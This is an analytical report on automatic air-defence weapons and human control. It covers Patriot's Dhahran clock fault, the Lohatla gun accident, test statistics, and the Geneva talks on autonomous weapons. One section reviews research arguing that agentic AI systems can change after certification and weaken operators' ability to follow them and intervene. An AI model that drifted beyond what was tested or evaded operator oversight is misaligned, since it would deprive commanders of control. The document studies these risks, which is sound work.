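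*Local crew authority* lets the crew at the weapon approve shots when they lose contact with headquarters. This keeps the defence working with a human check, but the crew may know less about friendly flights than the commander they can no longer reach. They need more training and enough staff to keep watch, and their superiors must accept that a small unit could shoot down a neutral aircraft without consulting them. Commanders can reduce this risk by limiting the authority to a fixed period, a small area or certain kinds of target. They have to set these limits before the link fails, and the crew need to have practised working without the link.

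## Software faults and what testing can show

A crew cannot use its authority to fire if its system shows no target. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. The Patriot battery covering the area did not engage the missile, although nobody had tampered with the battery's computer. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a tiny timekeeping error had grown until the radar was looking for the missile in the wrong place.

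### A clock error at Dhahran

When Patriot's radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it; otherwise, the system discards the detection as false.

The prediction depends on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, much as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short and used a value that was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about a millionth. The resulting error grew for as long as the system ran:

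*clock error after 100 hours = 360,000 seconds ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds*

| Running time | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second, but its report gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift would have been about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

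The rounding error alone does not explain the failure. To predict a missile's movement, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by one part in a million, the error almost cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses a second apart, the prediction would be wrong by about 2 millimetres. Skeel, a computer scientist, explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* why the error did not cancel. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Skeel does not name his source for this explanation, but it accounts for the failure.

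### What people could see

The operators could not have seen the fault, because it was in a number inside the computer and its only effect was that a missile did not appear. In *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper that reconstructs the event, Saǧlam (2016) writes that the crew expected the Scud because a unit ahead of them had tracked it. Their own display did not show it, so they had no shot to approve or veto in either mode.

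Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, was watching a monitor in a bunker when he saw the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base. He could tell that the battery's radar was not tracking it, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). At the speed GAO gives, a Scud covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero, but it took 60 to 90 seconds, so Hollars could not have corrected the fault in time even if he had known the cause at that moment.

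The Army had a better chance to prevent the failure in the preceding two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Since the shift was proportional to running time, a single multiplication would have shown that tracking would fail after 20 hours. Officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that crews never ran their systems for that long. Restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the failure, but the warning officials sent to users on 21 February referred to "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials also corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

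Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Army investigators therefore said they would never know the cause for certain, but that a software fault was most likely. After its auditors checked the relevant machine instructions, GAO stated more firmly that the fault caused the failure. The gate had shifted by five times the tolerable amount, so GAO's conclusion is hard to doubt.

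### The gun at Lohatla

In 2007, a mechanical fault killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. The press described the weapon, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, as "computerised", and some people speculated that its software had malfunctioned. Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, gave parliament a different account as defence minister. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart. Their crews had set them to manual mode and clamped the barrels to fire at targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and fired along the row.

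Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a board of inquiry found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun of this type in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a safer design and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

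The police also ruled out a software fault and negligence. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) quotes Richard Young, a defence technology executive, who disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc. Outsiders cannot settle the point because the government did not publish the board's report. An opposition party demanded its release (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008) and was still asking under a later minister (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha report*).

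The gun was not choosing targets, so the accident is poor evidence about automatic target selection. It does show a limit of human supervision. Accounts of how long the fatal burst lasted range from an eighth of a second, in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), to two seconds, in Engelbrecht's article. No supervisor could have intervened reliably in that time, but a metal stop could have kept the gun from turning towards its neighbours.

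### What each kind of test can reveal

Developers start by testing the smallest parts of a program, giving each an input and comparing the result with the right answer. This is cheap, and it lets them try extreme conditions without waiting for them. To imitate 100 hours of operation, for example, a tester could set Patriot's clock to 3.6 million tenths of a second. But if Skeel is right, each method of converting the time would have passed its own test, because each was accurate to about a millionth, and the fault appeared only when the program combined them. Finding such a fault requires an integration test, in which the parts run together. In the early 1990s GAO found that approaches to testing critical defence software were often flawed, citing the omission of system-level integration tests as an example.

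Simulation lets testers run thousands of attacks, including raids that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage, but the results are only as accurate as the model of the threat. Before the Gulf War, Patriot had never faced a Scud, and the Army learned how the missiles flew as Iraq launched them. A simulation also leaves out whatever its designers did not think mattered. If every simulated battle had begun just after the crew switched the system on, no number of runs would have exposed the clock error.

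In trials with crews, testers can see whether operators understand the display, share information and stop a wrong shot. But trials rarely reproduce the long wait before an attack. A crew in a two-week test knows that an attack will come, while a unit in service may wait months for one. Operators may therefore be more alert in trials than in service.

Live firing is the only test of the whole sequence, from the radar to the interceptor's warhead. Such tests are few because each shot uses up an interceptor and a target. Safety also limits their realism, because nobody will fly a missile straight at a crewed ship. The U.S. Navy has therefore used the Self Defense Test Ship, an old, remotely controlled destroyer with no crew, to test close-in weapons against targets that come dangerously near. These tests cannot show how sailors would behave with a missile seconds away. Live firing also provides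 more information about missed engagements than false ones, since no one would put a piloted aircraft in front of a loaded launcher to see whether the system would fire at it.

A gun can also fire successfully despite a worn part. Two days before the Lohatla accident, another battery did the same exercise, and each of its eight guns fired between 500 and 800 rounds. If ten of the army's 48 guns already had sheared pins, a random group of eight would have included at least one gun with a sheared pin 87% of the time. Inspecting the gearboxes would have revealed any sheared pins that went unnoticed during the firing.

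Cyber tests differ from the others because the opponent looks for the weakest point, so testers cannot use the number of failed intrusions to calculate the probability that the next one will fail. A test team that gets in, as the teams in GAO's 2018 review often did, proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that the team did not find a way in with the time and tools it had.

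### How many trials a low error rate takes

For faults that do occur at random, statistics gives a limit to what a successful series of tests can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can look for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

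The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a series this long without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 61,500 | 1 in 20,500 |

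The first row represents the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in Iraq in 2003. It uses the exact formula because the approximation is rough for small numbers. Even if Patriot intercepted all nine, that record is compatible with a system that misses more than a quarter of such missiles.

The last row concerns false engagements. In the same war, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that a new system has a lower rate, testers would need about 61,500 trials without a wrongful engagement. If one occurred, they would need about 97,000 trials in total. The 2003 rate is itself uncertain, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 6,500.

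Testers could feasibly reach 61,500 trials, because a trial need not include a launch. They could disconnect the launchers, leave the radar running near a busy airport and record every aircraft the system would have fired at. At 1,000 flights a day, this would take about two months. But most of these flights would be airliners on published routes with working transponders. The bound applies to combat only if the trials resemble combat, with damaged aircraft, missing IFF replies, jamming and real attackers in the same airspace. Simulators can add such conditions, but the bound then applies only to the system's performance in simulation.

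The trials must also be independent, as Dhahran illustrates. The clock error would not have caused a failure in any of a thousand one-hour tests of the faulty Patriot. The formula would then have put the failure rate below 0.3%, although the system was certain to lose any Scud after running for 100 hours. A single long test would have exposed the fault, which more one-hour tests could not have done. The Patriot office ran an endurance test after the war.

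Any change to the software can invalidate the results of earlier trials. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and the Navy has corrected Aegis since the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Strictly, each new version has no test record. In practice, engineers repeat some of the old tests and judge which results the change could have affected. In Skeel's account, the change that spoilt Patriot's tracking was meant to improve it, which suggests how this approach can fail.

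Engineers can also inspect a system's design, but the formula assumes that they know only its test results. A stop that physically blocks a gun from turning towards its neighbours needs a few strength tests and regular inspection, not 61,500 firings. No similar barrier can distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy one, so the number of tests matters more for identification.

### When a trial leaves the script

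Patriot's developers assumed that operators would compensate for the system's known errors in classifying aircraft, but Hawley writes that nobody tested this assumption. The two friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 showed that it was wrong. Hawley observed in 2017 that crews still made similar errors in later trials of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

Unscripted events matter for a trial's statistics as well as for training because they are the most representative of combat, where an attacker will not follow a script. In the 2006 test described earlier, however, planners restricted or scripted events to work around the crews' weak skills. Hawley calls the result a "hollow test", a term he takes from GAO for an event that meets the requirement to hold a test but adds little knowledge. If an undertrained crew shoots down a simulated friend, evaluators cannot tell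 whether to blame the software or the training, and they learn no more if the crew succeeds only because the hard cases were left out.

Hawley also objects that evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires to measure operators' performance, although operators new to a system may not know what they have failed to understand. The Army classed soldiers' performance as a matter of support for the system, separate from the system's performance. This affected what happened after a test. The manager of a weapon programme had to submit a plan for correcting faults in hardware and software, but nobody had to submit one for training, because the Army's independent evaluator believed it had no authority to demand this from the commands responsible.

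His broadest criticism is that most serious testing comes too late to change the design. He describes the path from fixed requirements to a nearly finished system as an "irreversible waterfall" because there is seldom time or money to go back. A late test can still lead to a software correction or a warning in the manual, but it is much less likely to give operators a new way to intervene in an automatic engagement, which he found missing from Patriot.

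He recommends building prototypes early and letting expert operators try them in real time. He admits that specialists like him give better advice once a prototype exists than while a system is on paper, which also supports building one early. His evidence comes mainly from one weapon in one army, but he took part in the 2006 test, and the reviews he cites by GAO and the Defense Science Board also criticised the Army for sending poorly prepared crews into trials.

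### Software that learns or acts by itself

GAO's auditors could trace the Dhahran failure to particular machine instructions. Testers cannot do this with a neural network trained to recognise aircraft, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of values set in training, which people cannot read as rules. They have to judge the network mainly by how it classifies sample images, so the limits on counting trials apply in full. Retraining it on new images can also change how it classifies old ones.

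Agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal through many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and remembers earlier work, adds further difficulties. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether current methods can deliver that. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, in four groups. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight.

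| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agentic system can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define the system's behaviour, inputs and connections well enough to sample them | It may choose new sources and tools, or gain new sub-agents, after certification |
| The system and its goals stay the same after the test | Its memory grows, so test results can go out of date without any software update |
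| Parts that work separately also work together | Two agents can each give a valid answer, and the answers can conflict |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | It is harder to follow and leaves less time to intervene |

Patriot had a simple version of the memory problem. A system that had run for 100 hours behaved differently from one that had just started, although nobody had changed the software. The system's error grew in proportion to its running time, and a restart removed it. An agent's memory may affect its behaviour in ways that no formula predicts, and clearing that memory would also remove information the agent needs.

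Richard and colleagues see the main weakness in the inference from test results to behaviour in the field. Even a thousand good results may be accurate only for a system that has since changed. They think testers can support narrower claims if methods mature, for example that a system stays within a defined mission or that its results vary between runs only within a stated limit. They also favour limits that the software enforces while it is running. In air defence, such a limit might prevent an agent from labelling a track hostile after a valid IFF reply. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring in service, and approval to use the system would expire under conditions set in advance.

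The paper is a review supported by expert interviews and reports no trial of a military system. It excludes rule-based software and conventional machine learning, and so probably most of the automatic weapons now in use. An agent could still affect those weapons by selecting which tracks or warnings reach the crew. The largest gap for human oversight is that Richard and colleagues do not assess how to test whether people can supervise such a system. They say this would require studies of human operators and a stable measure of the system's performance.

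### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

As these problems grew harder, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that independently checks weapon tests, to shrink from 94 people to 46 on 27 May 2025 (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). He wrote that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He expected to save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025). The order also ended contractor support within seven days, although leaders could ask for exceptions (The Washington Times, 2025). The advocacy group POGO points out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*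 that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise and that the office's legal duties had not changed.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The office had gained a technical director and a section for space and strategic warfare, but had lost its senior civilian deputies and many of the action officers who assess individual weapons. GAO concluded that this had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. With 46 people, the office had nearly four systems per staff member on average, compared with fewer than two had it kept its old staff. The Washington Times reported that the number of civilians was to drop from 82 to 30, while the military staff was to grow from 12 to 15.

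The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the cuts did not cancel those tests. The cuts left fewer people outside a weapon's programme to question an easy test script or notice that a report has left out awkward results. Hegseth's concern about delay has some basis, since soldiers died at Dhahran while a software correction was on its way. But wartime transport held up that correction, and the Army had misjudged its urgency. Nobody has publicly traced a fault in an air defence weapon to the cuts. Such a fault might take years to appear, and DOT&E's reports are one of the few places where the public could read about it.

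## Rules on human control and the dispute about them

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot and Phalanx therefore count as autonomous in automatic mode, although their crews can still stop them.

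### An American standard with an exemption

The directive sets no minimum time or amount of information for human judgement, but it does set requirements for the equipment. For example, a weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show them its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off (Wood 2026). Both friendly-fire cases described earlier involved failures of this kind. In 2003, Patriot crews did not know that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and in 2024, the *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that the ship's IFF system was faulty.

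Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts from this review operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed sites, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review. Phalanx on a destroyer and Trophy on a tank fit the exemption closely. An interceptor in orbit that fired without a human decision would probably need senior approval, because it would not be defending a crewed site or vehicle at close range.

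A weapon qualifies for the exemption only if it has a supervisor who can stop it, yet the exemption covers the attacks that leave the supervisor least time to do so. A supervisor may still be useful after a first mistake, as in the minute between the *Gettysburg*'s two shots, but may add almost nothing against a single fast missile.

The standard of "appropriate" judgement was still in force in 2026. Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes it as current policy in the group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, though smaller amendments since 2023 are possible. She objects that the wording is so vague that an operator who merely scans a recommendation before authorising it could satisfy the standard, and so could a system that acts with no approval at all.

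The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic have also argued over who decides what limits apply to AI in lethal operations. According to ARI, the dispute became public in March 2026 and led to a lawsuit over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The military reportedly used Anthropic's model, as part of a system called Maven, to generate targets in Iran. Planners choosing strike targets usually have far more time than a crew facing a missile, so this use is weak evidence of what limits either side would accept in missile defence.

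### Legal duties when people decide in advance

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight a war, applies to these weapons whatever a ministry's own policy requires, and it covers defensive as well as offensive fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three of its main duties: to distinguish between civilians and combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions to protect them. An operator can in principle consider these duties for each target in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode commanders have to do most of this before any target appears.

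In automatic mode, *distinction* depends on the firing criteria. A commander who lets a gun fire at anything fast, low and inbound needs good reason to believe that no civilian aircraft there will match that description. *Proportionality* means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Stopping a missile that is about to hit a warship usually brings a large advantage at little risk to civilians, but the balance may change if wreckage would fall on a town. *Precautions* include checking flight schedules, warning traffic to keep away and leaving automatic mode when the threat has passed.

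The legal standard for commanders is what they could reasonably expect. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), automatic transcripts of expert group debates on autonomous weapons, Singapore's delegate points out that the law does not require perfect prediction. Norway's delegate adds that attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which can call for a new judgement when circumstances change. A decision made before activation may therefore be enough for a short engagement but not for a long deployment.

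Limiting the time a system spends in automatic mode reduces the risk that it fires at an airliner, even if no supervisor could react fast enough to stop a shot. In an invented example, an airliner strays into the defended zone once every 100 hours, and one such airliner in 1,000 meets the firing criteria. The chance that the system fires at an airliner is then 0.001% over one hour in automatic mode and about 0.7% over 30 continuous days.

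These three duties protect civilians but not a force's own aircraft, so a commander could comply with all of them and still cause a shootdown like those of 2003 and 2024. Directive 3000.09 is broader in this respect, because its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements of every kind.

### The argument over wording in Geneva

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the last week of the group's three-year mandate, delegates debated how much control people must keep once a weapon is active. Four of the proposals would have affected air defence crews in different ways.

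| Proposal from | What people would have to do | Likely effect on an air defence crew |
|---|---|---|
| The chair | Determine, from the anticipated effects, that the use will be lawful; control may be direct or indirect | A judgement before activation could be enough |
| Ireland | Also keep the capacity to act on that judgement throughout the operation | The crew might need a working way to stop the system until the end |
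| Israel | Exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use is lawful | No separate judgement for each use |
| United States | Be able to cancel an engagement or intervene where feasible | No veto when there is too little time |

Singapore used air defence to argue against the Irish wording. Its delegate said that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully if threats arrive within seconds. Finland's delegate added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway's delegate did not think the Irish wording required constant control. In Norway's view, people must be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires one. Under that reading, a Phalanx crew would not have to review every burst but would need to be able to switch the gun off if they learned that an airliner was approaching.

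The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, took a similar view. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

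Anti-missile systems would mostly belong in the restricted group. One restriction the ICRC proposed in Geneva would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, rather than objects that become targets through their use. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, and a close-in gun covers a small area. The ICRC's criteria therefore seem to allow automatic missile defence, although its delegate did not discuss such systems by name. A system that also fires at aircraft would have more difficulty meeting the criteria, because it may mistake an airliner for a fighter.

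The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from the draft. Norway's delegate described it as a practical way to keep a system's actions in line with what the commander intended. If a battery needed new authorisation after every five engagements, and each authorisation took 10 seconds, it would have to pause five times against 30 drones, for 50 seconds in total. That might be acceptable if the drones were slow and left 150 seconds to decide. The limit would never apply against four fast missiles. It could help most when a faulty sensor produced one false track after another.

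Israel, which relies on Iron Dome, wanted fewer limits. Its delegation said people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it, and that humanitarian law does not require a human determination for each use. It regarded the listed safeguards as optional. This approach suits a rocket defence whose staff decide in advance which places to protect. But if no particular person has to judge the weapon lawful for a given place and time, it will be harder to hold anyone responsible for a wrong shot.

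At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate objected to any new restrictions, saying that he saw no convincing argument for them and that states should choose their own forms of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, meeting transcript).

### What the group agreed

The group adopted its report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also includes measures to reduce risks, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

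The report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon probably covers many existing air defences. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function, according to another United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as one formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a class is still covered. On this reading, the description probably includes a Phalanx that can fire at any fast incoming object, perhaps even while its crew keep it in manual mode.

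The July draft's passage on human control referred to "human judgment and control", but in the final week of the talks the chair proposed "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly describes "control". Pakistan's delegate warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must supervise a weapon continuously. The chair's later summary uses the new order, so the change evidently survived.

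Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. A United Nations transcript shows that Armenia's delegate had welcomed safeguards on reliability in the revised draft of 3 September, so at least the reference to reliability seems to have been deleted in the last two days of the talks. Human Rights Watch also says the text now covers only humanitarian law, whereas the chair's summary refers more broadly to law applicable in armed conflict.

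For air defence, the loss of reliability and traceability may matter more than the order of the words. Reliability covers errors such as Patriot classifying a Tornado as a missile. Traceability would help investigators learn why a system fired or failed to fire, which was difficult at Dhahran because the battery had no data recorder. States can still require both in their own rules.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Other states may read it differently, but they would have difficulty using it to prove that an automatic interception was unlawful.

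### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, but there was no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", reports Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend the accord's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

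In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, about 55% of the total, but under the consensus rule a single state can block a decision. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a United Nations General Assembly committee in October. An air defence crew's obligations still come from existing law and national rules.

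### Whether practice has already lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue in their study of air defence that armed forces may be setting a standard for human control through the weapons they use, while diplomats argue about wording. They start from "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013 as a condition for individual attacks. Belgium's delegate recalled in Geneva that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for states that wanted the stronger phrase.

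Bode and Watts call human control over air defences "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators often cannot deliberate, because the machine is too fast, the task too complex and the demands on them too great. Second, human control has come to mean less as armed forces have handed one task after another to computers, leaving operators with roles that are small but "impossibly complex". Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that nominal supervision is acceptable.

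The evidence for the first part of the argument is strong, with the Tornado shootdown a clear example, but the evidence for a norm is weaker. Bode and Watts infer the norm from what states build and operate, but their catalogue rarely shows how often crews use automatic mode or whether commanders consider the supervision adequate. The Army's changes to Patriot training after 2003 suggest that at least one service found it inadequate. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical, because they did not lead armed forces to reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

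The Geneva debate gives Bode and Watts's argument some new support. Singapore cited the speed of air defence in rejecting a general duty to keep control throughout an operation, which is the kind of influence they had warned of five years earlier. But existing weapons can also serve as a precedent for stricter rules. The ICRC said its proposed limits on targets, duration and area reflect how armed forces already use autonomous weapons.

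Bode and Watts want international law to require three things of operators in each targeting situation, besides the ability to abort:

- *Functional understanding.* They know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail.
- *Situational understanding.* They know enough about what is happening around them.
- *Capacity to scrutinise.* They can question the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

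The first two conditions address the failures of 2003 and 2024 well. Crews can gain functional understanding in training and much of their situational understanding before an attack. The third condition is much harder to meet against fast missiles. A law requiring an operator to scrutinise the target before the *Gravely*'s gun fired might have prohibited that last-second interception or made the scrutiny a formality. Bode and Watts describe their conditions as hard boundaries, so they would have to accept more missed engagements or allow an exception for missile defence.

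### Control through earlier decisions

Wood rejects the idea that control must continue until the moment of firing. He thinks some versions of meaningful human control amount to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. In his view, even a weapon that nobody can recall or redirect can carry out its user's will if a person chose to deploy it and set limits on its targets and operation. If he is right, the argument applies even more easily to most air defences, because their crews can usually still intervene.

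Wood compares such a weapon to an office thermostat. Once he has set it to 72°F (22°C), it heats or cools the room without further instructions. In a later version, it adjusts the temperature to how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and the cold harms a visiting colleague who has a medical condition. Wood argues that the thermostat was under his control all along, even if he could change the setting only early in the morning, and that he was at fault for forgetting his colleague's needs.

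The comparison works for an airliner on a published route that staff forgot to enter into the system. The commander is responsible for the omission, and the system followed its settings. The comparison also works fairly well for a damaged friendly jet that returns low and fast. Nobody could know which aircraft would return this way, but a commander could expect that one might, and could set up a safe corridor or limit the time in automatic mode.

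The argument from prior intent works less well for the F/A-18 that a Patriot interceptor hit in 2003 after a launch at a false track. The commanders wanted to stop ballistic missiles, but the firing criteria expressed that aim imperfectly, and the shot followed the criteria rather than the aim. Prior intent therefore does not cover every object that meets the criteria, although commanders may still be responsible for using a system with known faults.

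Wood's argument is also more demanding than it first appears. He accepts that an operator who presses a button without understanding the machine or the situation may not have meaningful control. The same must be true of a commander who sets limits in advance without that understanding. Patriot's users in 2003 could not choose limits that allowed for an error they did not expect. Circumstances can also change after activation, and a commander who has given up the power to intervene cannot act on new information. This matters much less when the deployment is short and the area is small and closed.

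Hawley's narrower case for automation applies to mass attacks by ballistic missiles but not to crowded airspace. When many missiles are arriving and few friendly aircraft are flying, requiring approval for each shot is likely to cause far more missed engagements than it prevents false ones. The system can still mistake an unexpected aircraft for a missile, as it did in both of the 2003 shootdowns. Commanders could reduce this danger by clearing the airspace first, or by enabling automatic fire only while a separate sensor confirms a raid.

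### A minimum time for human review

A fixed minimum time for review would be easier to check than "appropriate" judgement or "meaningful" control. ARI proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, but little beyond that.

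A driver can check the situation by looking at the road, but an air defence operator may need to ask another ship whether an aircraft is friendly. Five seconds may therefore be enough to read the display but not to verify what it shows. ARI also cites research in which delays of about 10 seconds in position updates made combat identification worse, but that research concerns old data and does not establish how long a crew can safely wait while their data stay current. Viteznik acknowledges that five seconds would not necessarily have saved the Tornado.

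The table applies a five-second pause to the earlier illustrative attacks, on the assumption that the pause runs for all targets at once and one operator reviews them.

| Attack | Time to decide | Distance each target covers in 5 s | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone at 50 m/s | 150 s | 250 m | 5 s |
| Thirty drones at 50 m/s | 150 s | 250 m | 0.17 s |
| One missile at 300 m/s | 62 s | 1.5 km | 5 s |
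| One missile at 900 m/s | 11.5 s | 4.5 km | 5 s |
| Four missiles at 900 m/s | 11.5 s | 4.5 km | 1.25 s |

The pause makes almost no difference against a single slow drone, when the crew could take much longer, but it uses more than 40% of the decision window against one fast missile. In a mass attack, the system could pause as required and still leave the operator almost no time to look at each target. If the rule instead guaranteed five seconds of attention per target, the operator would need 20 seconds for four fast missiles, longer than the decision window.

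ARI avoids the worst of these drawbacks by exempting vehicle protection systems, defences against rockets and shells, and other interceptions of inbound munitions. Commanders could also waive the pause when operations required it. The pause would apply by default to decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. These limits make the proposal practical, but they also exclude most of the cases in which an automatic defence leaves too little time for judgement.

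The exclusion for inbound munitions also depends on correct identification. The Tornado and the jets near the *Gettysburg* were all mistaken for missiles, so the exclusion would have appeared to cover them, and the pause would probably not have applied. A stricter rule could require the pause whenever an object might be an aircraft, however the system had labelled it. That would have given the Tornado's crew a slightly better chance, but a real missile flying at 900 metres per second would have come 4.5 kilometres closer before the battery could fire.
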